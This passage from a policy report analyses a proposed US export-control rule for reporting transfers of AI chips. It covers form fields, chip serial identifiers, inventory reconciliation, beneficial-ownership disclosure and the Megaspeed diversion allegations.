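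BIS cannot tell from the disagreement alone who is at fault. The other 30 servers may be on a second lorry that is late. If they aren't, BIS can ask for the delivery note and the payment records. If the buyer signed for 120 servers and refused to pay for the rest, it was probably telling the truth, and the seller and the carrier would have to explain where the 30 went. If it signed for all 150 and paid without complaint, it probably filed a false report.

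Nuclear regulators expect some disagreements of this kind. Their rules on the most sensitive nuclear materials require extra reporting when an export has a significant "shipper-receiver difference", according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. BIS could set a similar procedure in advance, with a deadline for both parties to produce their documents.

The draft's 100-item threshold would also leave BIS with many unmatched reports from firms that had obeyed the rule. If the buyer had received only 90 servers, it could argue that it had no duty to report, and all 150 would look overdue. Conversely, a firm that bought 60 servers from each of three small sellers would have to report 180, while none of the sellers would have to report anything. The NRC avoids this problem because it tracks each source individually. BIS could largely avoid it by requiring the second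 party to respond whenever the first one files, whatever the quantity.

Sometimes BIS will be able to enforce the reporting duty against only one of the two parties. The rules for spent nuclear fuel in the eCFR address this by requiring a storage site that receives fuel from abroad to complete both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the form and to verify the fuel's identity. An American-owned data centre that bought used servers from an uncooperative foreign reseller could likewise complete both parts and verify the servers' identity.

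### Making it worthwhile to report

A reporting rule can give sellers a reason to file, as California's does for car sales. A seller there must notify the state within five days of handing over a car. A seller who has made a genuine sale and filed the notice is generally no longer liable for the new owner's parking tickets, or for the car if the new owner abandons it. Without the notice, tickets would go to the seller, whose address is still on record. The notice alone does not complete the transfer in the state's records, because the buyer must also apply for title.

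BIS could offer chip sellers a similar release. Once the buyer had confirmed the serial numbers, the seller would no longer have to account for the servers. Sellers would have a reason to press buyers to confirm, perhaps by holding back part of the warranty until they did. A request from the seller would be more useful than a reminder from BIS, because the seller already has a business relationship with the buyer.

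The release should not protect a seller who knew that the servers were going to a prohibited user, or who ignored obvious signs of it. Otherwise, a seller could invent a shell company, report a sale to it and gain protection for smuggling. An honest seller also needs some protection against a buyer who receives the goods but refuses to confirm. A signed delivery note and proof of payment could replace the buyer's confirmation.

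A release from liability is valuable only to someone who would otherwise be liable. Car owners already have that liability, but chip owners today generally do not have to account to BIS for every chip they once bought.

### Holding the last recorded owner responsible

BIS could create such a liability by making the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip. An inspector would give the holder a list of serial numbers and ask to see the machines. For each missing chip, the holder would need to show a confirmed transfer, proof of destruction or an earlier report of its loss. A holder with none of these would be in breach, and BIS would not have to prove that the holder had sold the chip to a smuggler. That could matter a great deal, because the evidence of the sale may be in China.

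The main objection is that this would punish victims of theft. A company that loses a server to thieves has already lost at least $200,000 worth of chips, and it would then face an investigation and perhaps a fine. An owner that expects a penalty for losing chips may also hide a theft, and BIS would then lose the chance to look for the chips soon after they were stolen.

A rule could excuse any holder that reports a theft promptly. The NRC's rules require licensees to report a lost or stolen radioactive source immediately, and its staff then record the loss in the tracking system. A chip rule could likewise suspend the holder's responsibility from the time of the report and restore it if the chip came back. The holder would be liable for hiding the theft or failing to notice it for months, but not for the theft itself.

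Smugglers could abuse this exception by claiming that the servers they had sold were stolen. BIS could ask for a police report and any insurance claim, so a smuggler would at least have to lie to the police and perhaps an insurer as well. A large false claim would also be hard to make convincing. An eight-GPU server weighs well over 100 kilograms, so stealing 100 of them would mean removing more than ten tonnes of equipment from a data centre. A false claim that two or three had been stolen would be much harder to disprove.

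Owners are in the best position to prevent theft, since they choose the building, the locks and the staff, but this does not justify fining an owner who took reasonable care. It is a better argument for requiring regular stocktaking, so that owners notice a theft early enough to report it.

Mistakes in the registry are a more serious problem. Under a strict last-holder rule, the senders in those 106 NRC transfers would have been responsible for sources that nobody had reported missing. Before treating a chip as missing, BIS should give holders time to correct the record, and it should probably wait until the registry has been through at least one annual check.

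The rule would also have little effect on shell companies, because the last recorded holder might be dissolved and have no money by the time an inspector arrived. It would mostly affect established distributors and cloud companies, which would have a strong reason to report each sale and get it confirmed. BIS could extend responsibility to whoever sold to the shell company, but only if that seller had failed to make reasonable checks. Otherwise the seller would be liable for a deception it could not have discovered.

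### Lessors, lenders and data-centre operators

In practice, the owner, the holder and the user of a server may be three different companies. The discussion so far has assumed that the seller and buyer keep the servers in their own buildings.

The draft works badly for a lessor. It does not cover the lease, but if the servers later move, the owner must report it. If a lessee in Johor sent its leased servers to China, the leasing company would be in breach for failing to report a move it did not know about. The lessor could require the lessee to give notice of any move, but a dishonest lessee would ignore the contract. It would be fairer to make the lessee report the move and the lessor report the start and end of the lease. The NRC's rule similarly applies to anyone who possesses a radioactive source, including someone who only stores it.

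The draft also puts the duty on the wrong company when a lender repossesses servers. If a lender takes title to a bankrupt cloud company's servers, the duty falls on the bankrupt company as the previous owner. That company may have no staff left to file the report and nothing to gain from filing. The lender is more likely to have a list of the servers, because they secured its loan, and it wants to find them all so that it can sell them. If 30 of the 150 servers on its list were missing, it would have its own reasons to report that. BIS should require the lender to file when it takes title or possession, whichever comes first.

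Data-centre operators often rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers. An operator knows when equipment enters and leaves the building, but it may not know the serial numbers, and its contract may not allow it to open a customer's racks. An operator that reported a customer would risk losing that customer's business, but it would usually have no share in the profits from smuggling. Operators are also easier to find than shell companies, because they have a building and other customers.

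In the Malaysian case, the shell company was never going to report that the GPUs had left, but the data centre operator could have, without knowing where the servers were going or what was inside them. A short notice that a customer had removed about 300 AI servers would have given BIS a reason to ask the shell company for the servers' new address.

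## Writing the report form and keeping the books

Under draft section 743.7, the previous owner would email BIS a spreadsheet with a row for each item, along with the purchase order if there was one. Each row would list the item's serial number, product name and ECCN, whether its owner had declared it lost, and the dates on which the transfer should begin and end. It would also give the names, addresses and telephone numbers of the new owner and of the new site's owner or operator.

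### What an analyst could do with these fields

The serial number is the most useful field, because it links reports about the same item. If two firms report selling the same server, or a server is found in Shenzhen, an analyst can look up the number and see who last reported having it. The product name and ECCN help catch misclassified goods and let BIS add up how much computing power a firm has bought. The lost-item field would show whether one owner loses far more servers than others do.

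The new owner's details can expose shell companies, since several buyers with the same telephone number are probably one buyer. Naming the site operator on the form gives BIS someone other than the owner to call. An analyst can also compare the number of servers at a site with its power supply. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 300 such servers need around 3 megawatts, and a site with only 1 megawatt could not run them all.

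The dates put reports in the right order when some arrive late, and show when a short journey has taken three weeks. The number of servers on the purchase order should match the number in the spreadsheet. The purchase order also shows the price, but that may not reveal much, because press reports suggest that smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones do in the United States, according to Grunewald and Fist.

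### What the form leaves out

The draft asks for the new owner's details but not the previous owner's name, address or telephone number. The thermal-camera rule it is based on requires all three for the exporter. BIS could often find the seller on the purchase order, but a gift has no purchase order, and the emailed report might come from a freight company.

The draft also doesn't ask for the previous location. BIS may already have it from an earlier report, but asking again would show whether the owner had moved the servers since then without reporting it. Even the new location may not be reported, because the draft requires the address of the site's owner or operator, which could be a head office in Kuala Lumpur when the servers are in Johor.

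BIS's older rule for high-performance computers requires other details that would be useful here: the licence number, the carrier, the waybill or bill of lading number, and a signed statement that the report is accurate. The waybill number is especially valuable because it leads to a record that neither the buyer nor the seller wrote.

The draft also uses the same fields for every event, whereas the NRC's rules for radioactive sources, published in the eCFR, have a separate list for each type of transaction. A chip lease report would need the lessee's name, the start and end dates and any option to buy. A destruction report would need the date, the method and some proof, but the draft only has a field for whether an item is lost. Identifying the people who ultimately control a buyer would take further fields.

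Finally, the draft requires one serial number per item, and an item is usually a whole server. An owner could remove a server's eight H100s, sell them and keep the case, and the registry would still show the server in place. The form should therefore list the serial number of every GPU inside.

The record below is for one of the 150 servers that the Singaporean cloud company sold to the Malaysian firm. All the names and numbers are fictitious.

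| Field | Sample entry | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Sale | No |
| Previous owner | Seller Pte Ltd, Singapore | No |
| Server serial number | SRV-004417 | Yes |
| Product name and ECCN | Server with eight H100s, 4A090 | Yes |
| GPUs inside | Eight serial numbers, 1650000000011 to 1650000000018 | No |
| Status | Not lost | Yes |
| Previous location | Hall 2, 10 Example Road, Singapore | No |
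| New owner | Buyer Sdn Bhd, Kuala Lumpur, with telephone number | Yes |
| New location | Hall 5, 20 Sample Street, Johor | No |
| Operator of new site | Host Sdn Bhd, Kuala Lumpur, with telephone number | Yes |
| Lease | None | No |
| Dates | Left 3 March, due 10 March | Yes |
| Carrier and waybill | Carrier Ltd, 555-0142 | No |
| BIS licence | L-000123 | No |
| Purchase order | Attached, for 150 servers | Yes |
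| Certification | Signed by the seller's export manager | No |

The licence number is there because BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence for a sale like this one.

### Which number identifies a chip

The draft defines the serial number as "the most tamper-resistant unique identifier present and inspectable on the device". That leaves whoever fills in the form to decide which identifier to use. If the seller copied a number from a label and the buyer took a different one from software, the registry would show one chip missing and another with no earlier record.

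Every Nvidia GPU has a printed serial number with a bar code, according to an Nvidia guide (2023). A warehouse worker can scan it without switching anything on, though they may have to open the server. But labels peel and smudge, and people can move them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that cameras filmed a defendant using a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and put them on the boxes of dummy servers. The dummies later fooled Commerce Department auditors, according to allegations reported by Fortune (2026).

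Nvidia's software can also read the serial number from the GPU itself, even if the label is damaged. However, according to the software's manual, several GPUs on one board may share a serial number. The manual also lists a GPU UUID, which is permanent and unique to each GPU but doesn't appear on any label.

Board and chassis numbers are less suitable because they stay with the board or case when a technician moves a GPU to another server. The driver assigns the "board ID" in Nvidia's software, so it is not a permanent hardware number. Board numbers are also easy to confuse with GPU numbers. In the sample output in Nvidia's guide, a baseboard and a GPU have the same serial number. The chassis number in that output is blank.

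A cryptographic identity is the hardest to copy. The H100 has secret keys built in at manufacture (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A checker can send the GPU a random number and use its signed reply to confirm which GPU it is. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists this number among the results of a check. The number changes each time, so a smuggler cannot replay an old reply. Nvidia already offers a service that verifies hardware this way, for a single GPU or a whole fleet.

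| Identifier | How someone reads it | How ordinary handling can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | By eye or with a scanner | The label peels, smudges or ends up on another device |
| Board or chassis number | From a label or with software | It stays behind when a technician moves the GPU |
| GPU UUID | With software | It is unreadable if the GPU fails |
| Cryptographic identity | By sending the GPU a challenge | The GPU cannot answer if it fails |

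Ansari thinks the cryptographic method needs more research before it could withstand a government that physically held the chips, but record-keeping does not require that level of security. The bigger drawbacks are that a warehouse would have to unpack and start every server to check it, and that BIS could not count on older chips such as the A100 having the feature.

Everyday reports should probably use the GPU's printed serial number, linked to its UUID and public key. Nvidia could give BIS all three when it sells the chip. Anyone who later switched on a relabelled server would then see that the numbers did not match.

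### Why the registry needs an opening inventory

When BIS receives the first report of a chip that is not in the registry, it cannot tell whether the owner bought the chip lawfully in 2023 or the serial number is false. An opening inventory solves this by listing the chips each owner has on a fixed date, so an unknown serial number reported after that date is a reason to investigate.

According to the NRC, licensees had to give its tracking system an opening inventory of their radioactive sources by 31 January 2009, the same date by which they had to begin reporting transactions. If the inventory had been due earlier, the system would have missed any sources that moved before transaction reporting began. Both steps came later than planned, as the 2006 rule in the Federal Register had set reporting deadlines in November 2007.

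Chip owners could produce a first list from the software that manages their servers, then check a sample by hand. BIS could compare their declarations with Nvidia's sales records. Undeclared chips would include smuggled ones, but also chips that had failed, chips whose owners ignored the rule, and chips in the United States that the rule did not cover. So the total would not measure smuggling, but the comparison would give investigators a list of serial numbers to trace.

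### Balancing the books

Once an owner has an opening inventory, the rest is ordinary stock-keeping:

**Opening stock + receipts − transfers out − destroyed − lost = closing stock**

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 1,000 H100s in 125 servers. During the year it buys 30 servers, sells 20 servers and scraps 40 failed GPUs. It should have 1,040 GPUs at the end of the year, but its staff count only 1,032.

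| | First attempt | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Receipts | +240 | +240 |
| Transfers out | −160 | −168 |
| Destroyed | −40 | −40 |
| Lost | 0 | 0 |
| Expected closing stock | 1,040 | 1,032 |
| Counted | 1,032 | 1,032 |
| Difference | 8 | 0 |

The company compares the serial numbers it counted with those in its records, because the totals do not show what went wrong. All eight missing GPUs belong to the same server. A shipping note shows that the server went back to the manufacturer for repair in November. The manufacturer decided that it was not worth repairing, kept it and gave the company a credit, but nobody recorded the change of ownership. The company gets written confirmation of the eight serial numbers, files the missing transfer report and corrects its books.

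The NRC's January check works much the same way. Licensees must resolve any differences before they confirm the list, and those who correct it through the help desk must send supporting documents, according to the NRC's *NSTS Annual Inventory Reconciliation*.

Comparing serial numbers can reveal errors even when the totals agree. If the manufacturer had replaced the broken server, the company would have had the expected 1,040 GPUs. But the registry would still have listed eight GPUs that the company no longer had and omitted their eight replacements.

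BIS could not do this calculation with the reports the draft requires. If each server counts as one item, the company never transferred more than 100 items in three months, so it would not have reported any of these changes. BIS could keep the threshold for prompt reports and still require a yearly statement listing every change, however small. It would also need to check some owners' stock in person, because an owner can lie about the count.

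### Proving destruction or loss

If the company had found no trace of the server, it could have recorded the eight GPUs as lost, and the books would still have balanced. Entries for loss and destruction therefore both need evidence.

A cryptographic check cannot confirm that a chip is dead, because a working chip that has been moved off site would also fail to respond. For GPUs under warranty, the best evidence would come from the manufacturer, which can examine a returned unit and confirm its serial number. For older GPUs, BIS could require a recycler with no ties to the owner to read each serial number before crushing the unit and then file its own report. The eCFR lists similar details for the disposal of radioactive sources, including the date, method, waste manifest number and container. BIS could also require recyclers to keep the remains for a few weeks so that inspectors could examine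 some of them.

Recyclers can be bribed, so BIS should also look for owners who report unusually many failures. At the 5 percent annual failure rate in the 2023 CNAS paper, an owner of 1,000 chips would expect to lose about 50 a year. If failures were independent, the number would rarely exceed 65 by chance. A faulty batch could produce many more, but the manufacturer would probably know about it. If an owner reported 300 failures and no other customer had a similar failure rate, BIS should ask the owner to explain.

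After confirming that a chip had been destroyed, BIS could ask the manufacturer to revoke its cryptographic identity. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware standards, notes that some deactivated identity certificates can become valid again. Revoking one permanently requires a separate mechanism, such as a published revocation list. A buyer who checked the list would know if a chip on sale was supposed to have been destroyed, but a buyer who wanted smuggled chips would have no reason to check.

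The owner of a lost chip should say when staff last counted it and provide logs showing when it was last online. If it disappeared on the way to a customer, the carrier should have a record of the claim. BIS could list the chip as missing while the owner searched, and as lost only after a set period. If the chip turned up later, the owner would add it back as a receipt.

### Emailed spreadsheets or an online system

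Grunewald and Fist want a rule that BIS could introduce without a larger budget, which is a good reason to start with reports sent by email. A small reseller can fill in a spreadsheet and email it without opening an account, and BIS already accepts several other reports this way. But Grunewald and Fist also want BIS to keep the information in a database, so someone would have to transfer it from the spreadsheets.

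That creates many chances for error. One sample serial number in Nvidia's guide is 0002622210000. A spreadsheet program will often treat this as a number and delete the first three zeros, and it may display other 13-digit serial numbers in scientific notation. The registry would then fail to match the seller's report with the buyer's, even though both had entered the serial number correctly. BIS could reduce the problem by formatting the serial number column of its template as text.

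A stricter file format would help a little more. For reports on encryption products, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required a plain-text file with six column headings that exporters could not change. BIS's software could read such files automatically, but it would find mistakes only after the exporter had sent the file.

An online system could catch many errors immediately, for example by rejecting a serial number with a missing digit or warning a seller who tries to transfer a chip registered to someone else. It could also prompt the buyer to confirm the delivery and give both sides a receipt. Large companies could connect their stock-control software directly, and small ones could use a web form.

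The NRC's early trouble with online accounts shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need an alternative for some filers. BIS already makes exceptions to electronic filing in other cases, such as when a party has no internet access. For some conventional weapons, it requires no separate report because it takes the information from exporters' customs filings, according to its reporting rules. It might do the same when chips first leave the United States, but a sale from Singapore to Malaysia produces no American customs filing.

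Email would be good enough for a trial with a few large companies. An online system is worth the extra cost for a permanent registry, because the registry is only useful if BIS can reliably match millions of serial numbers. BIS also needs a way to receive the reports its November 2026 rule requires, and the same system could handle those.

### Keeping the registry confidential

The registry would contain information that companies normally keep secret. A distributor's reports would amount to a list of its customers, and a cloud company's purchases would show competitors where it planned to expand.

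US law protects the reports fairly well from publication. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits BIS from publicly releasing information obtained through a reporting requirement, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. A competitor could not get the reports through a freedom-of-information request, but congressional committees could still ask for them. BIS could limit the damage from a leak by letting companies black out prices on purchase orders, since prices seem to be of little use in finding smugglers.

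Within the government, BIS investigators would need full access, but most other officials would not. Grunewald and Fist propose a joint team of BIS staff and intelligence analysts, who would probably also want to search the registry. BIS could log each search and require a second person to approve large downloads. The NRC takes similar care with its own system and says it sends a licensee's inventory only to the contact it has on file.

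Buyers of used servers would also benefit from limited access to the records. A buyer could enter a serial number and the seller's name, and the system would show only whether they matched. It should limit the number of searches, or someone could use it to work out who owned what.

Theft is a more serious danger than publication. With a stolen copy, foreign intelligence services would know where American companies keep their computing power, and smugglers would have genuine serial numbers to put on fake servers. Emailing spreadsheets would add to the risk, because copies would remain in the mailboxes of both BIS and the companies. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary.

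BIS could store site addresses separately from serial numbers, so that a thief would have to break into two systems to learn where each chip was. BIS would also need to guard against tampering, since an intruder working for a smuggler might change a chip's status to "destroyed". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a global registry in its plan for restricting AI training. According to Ansari, the plan would put chip records on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which past entries are very hard to change. BIS could get much of the same protection more cheaply by keeping dated backups offline and giving each company a signed receipt for every report.

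## Finding out who stands behind the buyer

Draft section 743.7 would require the new owner's name, address and telephone number. In the smuggling case that The Information reported, the Malaysian shell company that bought about 2,400 H100s could have given all three truthfully without mentioning the company in eastern China that had ordered the chips.

To find the real buyer, BIS would need to know the shell company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on its papers. Laws identify this person with an ownership test, a control test or both. Under an ownership test, anyone with more than a set percentage of the shares or votes is a beneficial owner. Under a control test, a beneficial owner is anyone who can appoint the directors, choose the chief executive or approve a large purchase. The ownership test is easier to apply because it produces a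 number. But it misses someone who acts through a nominee (a person who holds shares or an office on another's behalf), as some aircraft owners act through a trust.

### A chain of three companies

The fictitious sale of 150 servers by a Singaporean cloud company can serve as an example here. Call the Malaysian firm that bought them Buyer, and suppose that Holding, a Singaporean company, owns 60 percent of it. Offshore, a company in the British Virgin Islands, owns 60 percent of Holding, and a single investor owns 60 percent of Offshore. One way to calculate the investor's stake in Buyer is to multiply:

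**0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.216**

The investor's 21.6 percent stake is below both a 25 percent and a 50 percent threshold. But a majority shareholder can normally choose a company's directors. The investor's directors at Offshore decide how Offshore votes its shares in Holding, and Holding's directors decide how Holding votes its shares in Buyer. The investor can therefore decide where the servers go.

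A regulator can avoid this problem by working down the chain one company at a time. If the investor owns at least half of Offshore, the regulator treats everything Offshore owns as the investor's, and does the same at each step below. The investor then counts as owning all of Holding's 60 percent stake in Buyer. The US Treasury uses this method for financial sanctions.

| Investor's share of Offshore | Offshore's share of Holding | Holding's share of Buyer | Multiplied share | 25% or more? | 50% or more? | At least half at every step? |
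|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% | No | No | Yes |
| 80% | 70% | 60% | 33.6% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 49% | 100% | 100% | 49% | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, somebody else owns 51 percent of Offshore. If that person is independent, the investor probably doesn't control Offshore. If that person is a cousin who votes as the investor asks, the investor does control it, but only a control test would show this.

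The best ownership threshold depends on the consequence of crossing it. A 25 percent threshold with a control test suits a reporting rule, because naming an investor unnecessarily does little harm. A 50 percent threshold is easier to defend for an automatic ban on sales.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access depends instead on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. That test could miss an investor who lives in Shenzhen but owns the buyer through a parent company headquartered in Singapore. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to check whether anyone in China or certain other countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. These checks cover individuals, but the answers may stay in the exporters' files until BIS asks for them.

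### Adding up a group's purchases

Ownership data would also let BIS treat several small buyers as one large one. Suppose four companies buy servers from different sellers within three months, and the same investor has a stake in three of them:

| Company | Investor's share | Servers bought |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50 |
| B | 60% | 40 |
| C | 30% | 60 |
| D | None | 90 |

None of the four companies has bought more than 100 servers. If BIS groups companies at 50 percent ownership, A and B have 90 servers between them, still below the draft's limit. At 25 percent, C joins the group and the total is 150.

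BIS would need an identifier for each investor that does not depend on spelling, such as a passport number with a date of birth. It should leave out sales between members of a group to avoid counting the same servers twice. If a second investor also had 30 percent of C, C's servers would count towards two groups. BIS could still use the group totals to decide whom to ask about, but it could not add them together to estimate the whole market.

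The calculation works only if BIS learns of the small purchases, and under the draft it would not. Sellers cannot add up a group's purchases, because each knows only its own customer. The buyer should therefore have to name its affiliates and report once the group's total passes the limit. A dishonest group would not report, but BIS could still find it by combining the yearly stock statements with Nvidia's sales records. A fund that owns a quarter of each of several unrelated cloud companies would also show up as a group, so BIS should respond to a high total with questions rather than a penalty.

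BIS already adds up computing power for one purpose, though not by owner. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre's supply of computing power to companies with Chinese parents becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H100s). Morrison Foerster notes that this threshold applies across "linked data centers" (sites networked to work as a unit). Two unconnected sites with the same owner would apparently count separately.

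### What the records show about Megaspeed

Company records can reveal little about even a very large buyer, such as Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider with the unexplained gap of roughly 50,000 GPUs. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), which draws on business filings. Its only shareholder is Swiftdata, a Singaporean company formed in October 2023. The filings list the same two Singaporeans as director and company secretary of both companies. AsiaOne does not say who owns Swiftdata.

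The filings also leave it unclear who ran Megaspeed. Media reports say that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Huang Le, was managing director for eight months, until late 2023. Yet a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes her as chief executive in June 2025, when BIS agents interviewed her. Megaspeed says she left that August. She may have given up one post and kept another, but the filings do not list her as an officer.

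AsiaOne reports that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. It spent only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024, so it presumably acquired most of its equipment on credit or lease, or with customers' money. That can be proper, but whoever financed the growth may have had considerable influence without owning a share.

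Reuters found trade records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported H100 chips between 2024 and 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026). Reuters added that the shipments did not by themselves establish a violation.

### The allegations and the replies

The main allegation is that Megaspeed diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. The joint statement says the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

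The case became widely known in autumn 2026, after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Some House Republicans have called her a potential Chinese intelligence asset. China calls the claim a smear, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. The spying allegation is separate from the question of where the chips went.

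On 25 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. BIS will normally refuse those licences. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS does not say in the rule that any diversion took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

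Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In December 2025, it said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said that investigators "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the criminal investigation, which the government still described as open in November 2026. The joint statement also does not explain why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

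Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). The census could explain the missing 50,000, but others could check the result only if the firm published the serial numbers or showed them to BIS.

By the start of December 2026, the Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed, and public records did not establish that the company had sent chips to China illegally. Singapore had said that, as of February, it had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence there, though its investigation of the company continued. What Nvidia knew was also in dispute, and Jensen Huang was due to testify to the Senate on 3 December.

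### What disclosure would have told BIS

A duty to name beneficial owners and senior managers with each large purchase would have given BIS some of this information much earlier:

| Date | Event | What BIS could have learned from disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7Road International becomes Megaspeed | The former name, which would connect older records with newer ones |
| Late 2023 | Swiftdata appears and Megaspeed gets a new director | Who owns Swiftdata and who runs Megaspeed, from the next large purchase |
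| 2024 | Megaspeed's assets rise to $3 billion | The whole group's purchases, while they were still going on |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for sales records | Little, because the chip registry would already contain most of the sales |
| June 2025 | BIS interviews Alice Huang as chief executive | Her role, perhaps a year earlier |
| November 2026 | BIS lists seven companies | Any common owners, which names such as MSFusion and Speedmatrix do not reveal |

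The disclosures would have mattered most in 2024. If Swiftdata had a parent in China, an honest disclosure would have shown that Megaspeed needed licences. If it had no such parent, BIS would have had a signed statement of that and could have checked it before the group became so large.

BIS opened its investigation in 2024 without ownership reports, so having them might have saved months rather than years. Investigators would have learned sooner whose data centres to visit, but the reports would not have shown whether any chip had left its data centre.

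The form should also record who is paying for the servers, since Megaspeed's accounts suggest that most of the money did not come from its shareholders. It should record each company's registration number and country as well. Bot Mutiny places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

### The affiliates rule

BIS tried to deal with hidden ownership through its affiliates rule, issued in September 2025. Until then, an Entity List restriction applied to the company BIS named but not automatically to its legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it.

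The affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. It adds their stakes together, so if one listed company owns 30 percent of a buyer and another owns 25 percent, the buyer is restricted. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but does not know the size of its stake has to find out or get a licence.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks between the United States and China. Shortly before that year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in its notice, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce. BIS has yet to consider the public comments on the rule, so the rule could return unchanged in January, return in a different form or stay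 suspended.

BIS estimates in its extension notice that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes and a request to leave the Entity List takes 15 hours. The notice has no estimate of the time an exporter would spend tracing a customer's shareholders through several countries, which is likely to be most of the work.

The rule would have been hard to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule and from most of the ordinary grounds for judicial review. Diplomacy stopped the rule instead. A transfer-reporting rule could be stopped the same way if China objected strongly enough, though a duty to file reports is less provocative than a ban on thousands of subsidiaries.

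The affiliates rule also works only when BIS has already listed an owner. In 2024, it would not have applied to Megaspeed unless an owner above Swiftdata was listed. It would be more useful now, because Swiftdata could form an eighth company in the Philippines and, while the rule is suspended, the Entity List restrictions would not automatically apply to it. An exporter that knew the chips were for Megaspeed would still need a licence, but one that did not know who owned the new company might sell to it in good faith.

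### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous American companies. It required most small companies to give the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the name, date of birth, address and identity-document number of each beneficial owner. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had "substantial control" over it. Senior officers counted as having substantial control, so an American company would have had to name a chief executive in Alice Huang's position even if she owned no shares.

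FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file in the first year. It estimated the cost at about $85 for a company with a simple structure and $2,615 for one with a complex structure, and the total at $22.7 billion.

Small-business groups sued. In March 2024, a federal judge in Alabama held that the law exceeded Congress's powers, because forming a company is not in itself interstate commerce. In December 2024, a judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted that order the next month while the case continued, but by then a new administration had taken office. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report, and they could leave out American owners. An appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling in December 2025, but this did not undo FinCEN's exemption.

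The constitutional objection would be much weaker against a chip rule, because the rule would regulate foreign trade in controlled goods rather than the mere existence of a company. The cost objection would be weaker too. Even at FinCEN's higher figure, a report would cost $2,615 on an order for 150 servers containing $30 million worth of H100s. The Act's main political weakness was that it placed a duty on millions of harmless businesses, such as hairdressers and family landlords, and few buyers of controlled accelerators fit that description.

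BIS could not rely on the records FinCEN still collects alone. A smuggler's shell company in Texas no longer has to report its owners, and a Malaysian shell company never had to unless it registered in the United States.

### Checking the answer

The cheapest way to collect ownership information is to have the buyer sign a declaration. A nominee will sign whatever the real owner wants, so a declaration is not proof of ownership. But a false declaration is an offence that prosecutors can often prove more easily than smuggling, and a nominee who signs for five companies creates a pattern that BIS can find.

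Documents are harder to fake if BIS or the seller gets them directly from the company register. The GAO investigators who ordered radioactive sources with counterfeit licences showed the danger of accepting the buyer's own copies. Outsiders can use register records too. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, traces the supplier of four A100s bought by a Chinese state institute to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology company. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

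However, that supplier had not hidden its parent. In Megaspeed's case, the public filings identify Swiftdata and its two officers but no one behind them. Singapore has required companies to report their controllers to a central register since 2020, but only public agencies can search it. BIS would have to ask Singapore for help, and cooperation has not been smooth. Singapore says it asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed investigation in September 2025 and received little, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

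Sellers can notice things that no register contains, such as who negotiates the price and whose bank account the money comes from. C4ADS wants stronger checks on intermediaries for this reason. But a seller loses money if it finds a problem, and a small reseller may have neither the staff nor the desire to look for one.

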